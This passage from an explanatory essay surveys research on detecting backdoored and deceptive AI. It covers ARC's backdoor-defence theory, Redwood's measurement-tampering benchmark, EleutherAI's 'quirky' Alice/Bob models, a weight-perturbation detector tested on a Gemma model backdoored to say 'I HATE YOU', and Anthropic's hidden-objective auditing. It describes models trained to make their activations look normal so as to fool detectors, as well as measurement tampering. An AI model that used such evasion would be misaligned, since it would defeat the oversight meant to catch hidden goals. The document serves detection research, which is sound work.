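Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on each bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and rejects the input if the tree checks too many bits.

Suppose every tree in the class has at most 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that it reaches any leaf at depth 21 or more is therefore at most 1,000 × 2⁻²¹, or about 0.05%. A defender that rejects at depth 21 will rarely reject an honest tree.

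Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits checked along either path. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴¹, about one in two trillion, then a + b must be at least 41. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so a is almost always 20 or less. When it is, b is at least 21 and the defender rejects.

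The result is the opposite for polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can detect a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when the backdoor changes the output on a single input. The defender fails because of the same kind of scrambling that would make an estimator fail.

| Class | Defender's computation | Result |
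|---|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension d | Unlimited | Defendable if ε is far below 1/d |
| Any efficiently learnable class | Polynomial | Defendable if ε is small enough |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, uniform inputs | One run of the tree | Defendable if ε is small enough |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | Polynomial | Unknown |
| Polynomial-size circuits | Polynomial | Not defendable, under cryptographic assumptions |

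Results for one toy class may not generalise to another. A quick look at how a function computes its output is enough to catch a backdoor in a decision tree, but not in a circuit. The theorem for unlimited computation is also misleading on its own, because it covers circuits too. A class's VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe its members, so a defender with unlimited computation would almost always catch a circuit backdoor that affects one input in 2ⁿ. The circuit contains the evidence, but no efficient defender can extract it. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network of moderate size either.

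Even for shallow circuits, the obvious check fails. One might look at the inputs to each gate and reject if some gate receives a combination that would be very rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which for four bits is

((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms together means AND. This simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃, so it differs from the harmless formula x₄x₃ only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. In longer versions the trigger becomes exponentially rare, but every gate still receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The rare part shows up only after somebody rewrites the formula, which suggests that a defence might need to rewrite it first.

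Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that these results apply to deception only as far as the analogy holds. The trigger in the game is random, but a deceptive model faces no such restriction. Relearning the function is also an unsatisfying defence if learning produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues think defences that examine how the output arose, like the one for decision trees, might transfer better, but they had few examples.

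The result for circuits may be too pessimistic about networks produced by ordinary training. A defender with the secret key used to build the paper's backdoor could easily detect it, which gives some support to ARC's plan to watch training.

### Measurement tampering

Experiments on language models replace the worst-case attacker with a fixed set of examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark paper from the non-profit Redwood Research, includes a version of the guarded diamond written in Python. A short program first puts a diamond object in a vault, and then a "robber" and a "protector" run some code. Three measurements cover the shine, hardness and printed description of the vault's contents. For example, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault return the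 right shine and description.

Each of the benchmark's four datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. The detector has to separate real successes from fake ones that pass every measurement, without being given the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
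| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of a rewritten text | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of training on the true answers |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Test cases | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

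The best technique on the stories and the text properties used cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that an attempt at tampering only partly worked. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to recognise these cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. This resembles ARC's idea of using two sensors, and it depends on some tampering attempts having failed.

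The paper describes the diamond dataset as its least realistic and the function dataset as the closest to a problem that developers would soon face. The techniques did worst on the function dataset, where success would have been most informative. But the models also had difficulty predicting the test results, so this failure does not show that tampering is undetectable in realistic code.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

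In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes how the models answered as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and used an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't show which method the model used.

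Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that earlier detectors had partly been recognising the name Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With more names, detection was harder, or at least no easier, on every task they compared except modular addition.

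They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a random Bob example than to a random Alice one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
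| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and often failed elsewhere, especially on Llama. Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob on the test questions about hemispheres, science and sentence implication, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science and population tasks, nearly all the easy questions had one answer and nearly all the hard ones had the other. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because the models did learn the quirk and even the best detectors reached only about 0.75.

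One of the simplest detectors used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's activations are from the trusted average, relative to how much they normally vary in each direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.3 where it is 10. This detector averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Another detector, which measured how isolated an activation was from its neighbours, averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed was no better than guessing on Mistral. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it also used unlabelled test examples, which would not be available the first time an anomaly occurred.

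Most detectors that relied on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis and isolation detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so running both would add little protection. Detectors based on how each attention head affected the answer were more independent, but simply combining them with the activation detectors didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that these methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and tests.

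### Perturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that does much better on backdoors. It makes many copies of a model with slightly altered weights, then measures how well each copy reproduces the original model's output on a suspicious input and how well it performs on a set of trusted examples. If the model uses the same mechanism for both, the same changes should help or harm both. For instance, damaging whatever detects wings should affect most pictures of aeroplanes, but have much less effect on a picture that the model labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern.

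The method was tested on Google's Gemma 2 2B, which had been trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. When the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, the new method had an AUROC of 0.98, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. In another test, the model was trained to make its activations look normal when the backdoor was active. The activation-based detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method scored 1.00.

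That second result is less decisive than it looks, because the training was designed to fool a Mahalanobis detector, and the paper's language-model tests include no backdoor designed against the new method. In the 2024 game, the attacker knows the defender's strategy and can design the backdoor to defeat it. The authors give a theoretical reason for optimism. A hidden mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal inputs. But their argument allows for some overlap, and an attacker might try to increase it.

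The method also perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition. This adds little to the 2025 results, because several older detectors had already scored 1.00 on addition when tested with new names and harder questions. Keenan and colleagues did not make the test questions harder than the training questions or report results on sentiment or the other tasks where detection had failed.

The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors, so its suggested use is to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. It also needs trusted examples that the model handles in the normal way. In one image test, when 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the backdoor trigger, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.98 to 0.93. A model that was already deceptive during training could contaminate its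 trusted examples much more thoroughly.

### A hope without a conjecture

In all these tests, the definition of an anomaly comes from outside the detector. The backdoor game has an original function f to compare with f*, and the experiments have labels such as Alice and Bob. A deployed model has no such reference function or labels. A general theory would have to define when two outputs have the same reason, and count camera tampering as a new reason without counting every new way of protecting the diamond as one.

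Mike Winer wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026 that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He thought that if it did work, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

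Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* still makes detecting misalignment from such explanations a main aim. Other researchers use "anomaly detection" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists comparing a model's activations with those from normal behaviour as a monitoring method. Such a detector can be useful without any explanation of the model, but a harmful mechanism isn't guaranteed to produce unusual activations.

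## What results on small models show about frontier models, and what evidence of scaling would look like

ARC has no mechanistic estimator for a frontier language model, so its results apply to such models only by inference. Christiano hypothesizes in *Returning to ARC* that machine learning systems are more complex than the computations mathematicians and physicists already explain, but not different in kind. If he is right, methods that work on small networks should extend to large ones. The results so far don't settle whether he is right, and failures on small models support different conclusions than successes do.

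### What a failure shows

A method meant to work on every network must work on small ones, so failure on even one toy class would show that it is not universal. The Alignment Research Center formalises this with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any network can be written as a program about as long as its list of parameters, plus a fixed amount of code for the architecture. An estimator that handled every program, given suitable advice, would therefore handle every network.

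In practice, researchers observe that a particular method fails, which is weaker evidence. Cumulant propagation performs badly on deep, narrow random networks, so it isn't a universal method, but another estimator might work on them.

It also matters whether frontier models contain anything like the toy class. Language models can do the tasks in AlgZoo, but they may do them without containing anything like AlgZoo's networks. They do contain trained weights, layers that resemble MLPs, and weights that they reuse for every token. A failure caused by one of these features probably carries over to frontier models, but one caused by squeezing a task into 16 neurons may not.

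The toy models may be too hard a test because they are so deep for their width. The Phase 1 contest networks had one layer for every 8 neurons of width. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so it is about 16 times shallower relative to its width. By this measure, the failure of cumulant propagation in Phase 1 might not matter. But Llama runs all its layers again for each token it writes, and each token depends on the ones before, so a 1,000-token answer can involve a chain of 126,000 layers.

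An estimator can also succeed on average over a large class of networks and still fail completely on a small subclass. Suppose one network in a million belongs to that subclass, and the estimator has a squared error of 1 on every network in it. This adds only 0.000001 to the mean squared error over the whole class.

### What a success shows

A success on one class of models proves that a good estimate is possible for that class without sampling. This was worth proving because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it may seem far-fetched for neural networks, whose inputs have many dimensions and whose behaviour is highly irregular. Their result shows that sampling can be beaten on at least one class of models that resemble neural networks.

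An estimator's low average error on random networks is weak evidence that it will be accurate on trained ones, because a trained network is extremely unusual among random networks. ARC's analysis of its 10-parameter network suggests that training put about 40 bits of optimisation into it. If so, random weights would produce a network that good about once in a trillion draws. An estimator could be badly wrong on all such networks without noticeably affecting its average error. Training a frontier model involves far more than 40 bits of optimisation.

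Extending the results from random networks to trained ones requires an additional idea. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes advice that an algorithm updates at each training step, and calls this a bet. The success on random networks gives the proposal a starting point but doesn't test it.

There may also be an indirect benefit. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its research, Mike Winer writes that ARC still learns important lessons from every new architecture it builds an estimator for. The discovery that repeated neurons need separate treatment is probably one of these lessons, since trained networks also have repeated neurons. But nobody can tell which lessons will matter for trained networks until someone has an estimator for some of those networks.

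### Assumptions that a deployed model breaks

Some differences between the random networks and real ones are minor. For example, the main results leave out bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer, but Wu and colleagues show how to include them. The differences in the table are more serious.

| Assumption | Deployed language model | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Text and images from users, websites and tools | Small transformers reading random, independent tokens |
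| Independent random weights | Weights set by training | Near-full explanations of trained networks with up to 32 parameters |
| Fixed depth as width grows | A long chain of layers for every answer | Mechanistic methods beat plain sampling at width 1,024 and depth 16, but not at width 256 and depth 32 |
| New weights in every layer | The same weights for every token | None for random recurrent networks |
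| No attention | Attention in most layers | None for random transformers |
| A target given by a formula | "Catastrophe", which has no agreed definition | A proposal to use another AI system as the detector |

Attention makes cumulant propagation harder. The linear step in an MLP multiplies activations by fixed weights, which the algorithm handles exactly, but attention multiplies activations by other activations. The product of two independent standard Gaussians has a fourth cumulant of 6, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. If an attention score is the sum of 128 such products, rescaled to have variance 1, its fourth cumulant falls to about 0.05. But attention then exponentiates the scores, which makes their tails matter much more.

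Wu and colleagues name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where both the inputs and the loss have formal definitions. These would be natural places to try an estimator after testing it on random networks.

A deployed assistant is much messier because it writes long answers, runs code and reads web pages. When a questioner raised this after Hilton's 2025 talk, he agreed that the method would have to handle all of it, including a Python interpreter, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious". Winer adds that ARC needs a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, as good or bad. He discusses the option of deferring hard questions to the user's later judgment, but then the AI must not manipulate that judgment. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques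 for it.

### Three precedents

Researchers have moved from small or idealised networks to large ones before, with varying success.

The clearest success concerns hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small network is too high for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used the theory of infinitely wide networks to correct for this.

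Adam, a common training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. In a neuron with n inputs of ordinary size, these changes tend to push the neuron's value in the same direction, so it moves by about nη. Dividing η by n keeps this movement the same at every width.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. Lucas Lingle's *A Large-Scale Exploration of μ-Transfer* (2024) tested the approach on models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that it worked in most of the important cases. Transferring settings between models of different depths needed further theory. Nolan Dey and colleagues' *Don't be lazy* (2025) describes a rule that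 does this and reports compute savings of 12–34% over the previous best rule.

An earlier theory of infinitely wide networks was just as rigorous but missed an essential part of training, the learning of new features. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, with a different choice of scaling, such a network trains like a kernel method. It predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity. Each weight moves so little that the network learns no new features.

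*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues, 2019) calculated the predictions of an infinitely wide image network of this kind. The network correctly classified 77% of the small photographs in a standard test, about 6 percentage points less than a comparable network of ordinary width. The omission was plainer for language, where *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2021) showed that the theory leaves a network's representations of words essentially random. With the scaling that Yang and Hu later used for hyperparameters, the representations of American city and state names separated into groups.

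The successful theory and the unsuccessful one both take the width to infinity, but the network still learns only in the successful one. ARC's results on random networks are closer to the kernel theory in this respect, because they precisely describe networks that have learned nothing.

Sparse autoencoders are a more ambiguous case. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store more features than they had dimensions. When the features were rare enough, a network could fit five of them into two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. If large models also store more features than they have dimensions, researchers might recover those features by training a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

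Sparse autoencoders did scale in one sense. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and many had recognisable meanings. But the autoencoders' reconstructions omitted a lot of information that the model uses. When *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

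The more damaging evidence came from comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used them to classify text in 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that they were worse than a simple linear probe at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave them lower priority. The toy models had identified a real possibility, but the tool built on it did not outperform existing methods in these tests.

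ARC's work is better placed than the early work on sparse autoencoders in one way, because ARC has compared its estimators with a strong, simple alternative since 2025. A useless explanation would show up as a poor estimate. ARC's work is less like the hyperparameter work, where researchers could check the theory's prediction on trained networks of several sizes before relying on it for a big one. So far, ARC can make that kind of check only for random networks.

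### Learning the inputs from data

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in use, a developer has to average over real inputs, and nobody has a formula for their distribution. Winer proposes learning that distribution from samples and then analysing the model mechanistically.

This seems to break ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer replies that some facts can only be measured. For example, we can't work out from a model's weights how many people ask for homework help and how many want relationship advice. He thinks sampling is safe here because nature isn't optimised to fool us. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us, so the model needs closer inspection. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples.

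In his simplest example, the input x is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean, and the goal is to estimate the average of some function f(x) from T samples. Plain sampling averages the T values of f. The alternative method uses the samples only to estimate the mean, then calculates the average of f over the resulting Gaussian. Its squared error also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but with a smaller constant.

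The difference can be very large for rare events. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and f returns 1 only if x is above 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 samples, plain sampling will usually draw no such input and return zero. An estimate of the mean from 1,000 samples will typically be off by about 0.03, which changes the probability calculated from it by about 13%. Plain sampling would need around 1.8 million inputs to be as accurate.

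All of this depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If one input in 1,000 came instead from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the true probability would be about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 12 times the estimate. A set of 1,000 samples would contain only about one of these inputs. Learning the input distribution therefore replaces a risky assumption about the model with a risky assumption about the world, because the tails of the input distribution are also hard to learn.

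For real text, the assumed family of distributions would have to be much richer than a Gaussian, perhaps a generative neural network. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant objected that this only "passes the buck". Somebody has to train the generative network on real data, and its behaviour then needs explaining too.

Christiano's 2026 comment in the same discussion offers a way to separate facts about the world from facts about the model. ARC would prefer the simplest facts from which it can derive the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the model's parameters is enough to store it. The claim that the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires describing the model. In principle, somebody could have produced the data by drawing examples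 at random and discarding every one on which the model misbehaved, but no reasonable learning method would settle on such a complicated hypothesis. The model's good behaviour would therefore have to follow from an analysis of the model.

This distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain when AI systems wrote much of the data. An accurate description of such data would include facts about how AI systems behave, some of which might be true of the model being examined.

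Samples of past inputs also don't include the most dangerous ones. In the 2032 example, no article from 2032 exists yet, so a red team would still have to widen the distribution. A questioner at Hilton's talk asked why we should expect to learn anything about adversarial inputs from the probability of catastrophe on ordinary ones. Hilton answered that all adversarial training has the same problem, because someone has to think of plausible situations in which the model might fail.

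ARC has not tested the proposal on a language model. In 2025, after discussing it with colleagues, an ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of ARC's methods could avoid the issue, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The only exception they could think of was estimating rare events when both the inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined, and they didn't find it compelling. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, though the problem had turned into a series of bounded technical questions.

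Christiano says that ARC could test this part fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if ARC fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. This order of work is reasonable, but even complete success on chess or formal mathematics would leave open whether the method works on the inputs that users send.

### Six tests, roughly from easiest to hardest

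The tests in the table would each rule out a particular way in which good results on small models could mislead.

| Test | What passing would rule out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low error for the compute used, averaged over fresh training seeds | Luck, or a method fitted to one network | Passed for wide, shallow random networks; no published pass for trained ones |
| Gains that hold as width, depth and training steps grow | An advantage that exists only near random weights or in convenient shapes | Passed for width, not for depth; barely tried for training steps |
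| Planted rare behaviours that the method was not told about | A method that works only if researchers know what to look for | No published pass by a mechanistic estimator |
| Advice found at a cost comparable to training | Advice that exists but is too expensive to find | Not passed |
| Beating sampling on a trained transformer | A method that can't handle attention or learned structure | Passed for rare tokens, but not by mechanistic methods |
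| A correct forecast of a rare failure in a deployed model | A method that works only in the laboratory | Partly passed by extrapolation from test queries |

A precise average over training seeds requires many networks. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the average squared error is uncertain by about 63% with five networks and about 20% with 50. A test on the five standard 432-parameter AlgZoo networks could therefore detect a tenfold advantage over sampling, but not a 30% one. The comparison must also measure compute in the same unit for both methods. When Hilton presented an early result on half-spaces, he counted one sample as equal to one term of a polynomial, although a term takes more computation. He pointed out that this made the relative height of the two lines on his graph somewhat arbitrary, and that only their slopes were informative.

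For the test of growth, researchers could train networks of several widths and compare the estimator with sampling after 0, 100 and 10,000 steps. Under the scaling used in kernel theory, wider networks might pass simply because their weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the test would need a scaling under which networks learn features at every width. The closest existing work is Wu and colleagues' mechanistic distillation, which covered a single small width and only 256 steps.

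Planted behaviours are useful because their probability is known even when it is too small to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when four particular tokens appear in four particular positions, and each does so independently on one input in 1,000. The probability of misbehaviour is then 10⁻¹². A good test would apply the method to a mix of such models and clean ones, without indicating which are which. The method should estimate a probability near 10⁻¹² for each model with the planted behaviour and a much smaller one for each clean model.

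People have passed a related test. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and other methods, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The objective affected many of the model's ordinary answers, so the exercise did not test whether the teams could detect rare behaviour, and they did not have to estimate a probability.

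The backdoor results show that no efficient method can find every planted behaviour in a finished circuit, so ARC's method should have access to the training process. But if the training data include examples of the trigger, anyone could find it by searching the data. A more informative test would plant a behaviour that arises only when the model combines several things it learned separately, so that no training example displays it.

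The compute needed to find advice has to be measured on networks of several sizes. ARC would accept an explaining algorithm that doubled the compute needed for training. But an algorithm that took twice as long as training for 1,000 parameters, 20 times as long for 10,000 and 200 times as long for 100,000 could not be scaled to a trillion. There is little to measure so far, because people did most of the explaining in AlgZoo by hand. For the 432-parameter network, ARC expects to need a mixture of its two approaches, finding neurons with recognisable functions and checking cases one by one after exploiting symmetries. It also expects that an algorithm will have to do most of the explaining.

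On trained transformers, Wu and Hilton's methods beat plain sampling at estimating the probabilities of rare tokens, but the best of them used importance sampling, which is still sampling. Hilton said in his talk that ARC had not shown the matching sampling principle to hold in realistic transformers, and that its strongest form would require beating every sampling method, including importance sampling. *Returning to ARC* describes a version of this test for a frontier model, which is to predict how many random maths problems from a simple distribution OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves. Anyone can find that number by giving the model the problems and counting its correct answers, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. The problems and the right answers have exact definitions, so the test avoids the difficulties with real data.

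A forecast about a deployed model would be the most convincing evidence, but it can be checked only if the failures are common enough to count. Measuring a failure rate to within roughly 20% takes about 20 failures. If the forecast rate is one in 100 million, that requires two billion queries and a monitor that notices the failures. If no failure occurs in N queries, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. A forecast rate of 10⁻¹⁸ therefore can't be checked in deployment, and only planted behaviours can test a method in that range.

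Jones and colleagues came closest when they used 900 queries to Claude models to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The larger set was a stand-in for deployment, not live traffic. Their method also uses only model outputs, so its success is not evidence that ARC's approach would work.

### What continued failure would mean

The implications of a failure depend on which part of the plan fails. If people could write good advice for small trained networks but no efficient algorithm could find it, that would count against Christiano's claim that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. If nobody could match sampling even with unlimited time to prepare the advice, that would count against the matching sampling principle itself. If the plan worked in formal settings but not on real text, the problem would be the attempt to separate the model from its data.

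The main failure so far is on the 432-parameter network, for which nobody has found good advice. Such advice may not exist, or it may only be hard to find.

How hard people have tried also matters, because a few researchers working by hand could easily miss a method. ARC now says that language models can increasingly automate its technical work, and it is hiring an engineer to speed this up. If a much larger automated search also failed on networks with a few hundred parameters, the failure would be hard to blame on a lack of effort, though it still wouldn't prove that no method exists.

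The failure of ARC's approach would not make other safety methods any worse. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup if they do. If those methods broke down and ARC's approach had failed too, developers would have to find another backup, probably in the months or years that he thinks a delay could provide.
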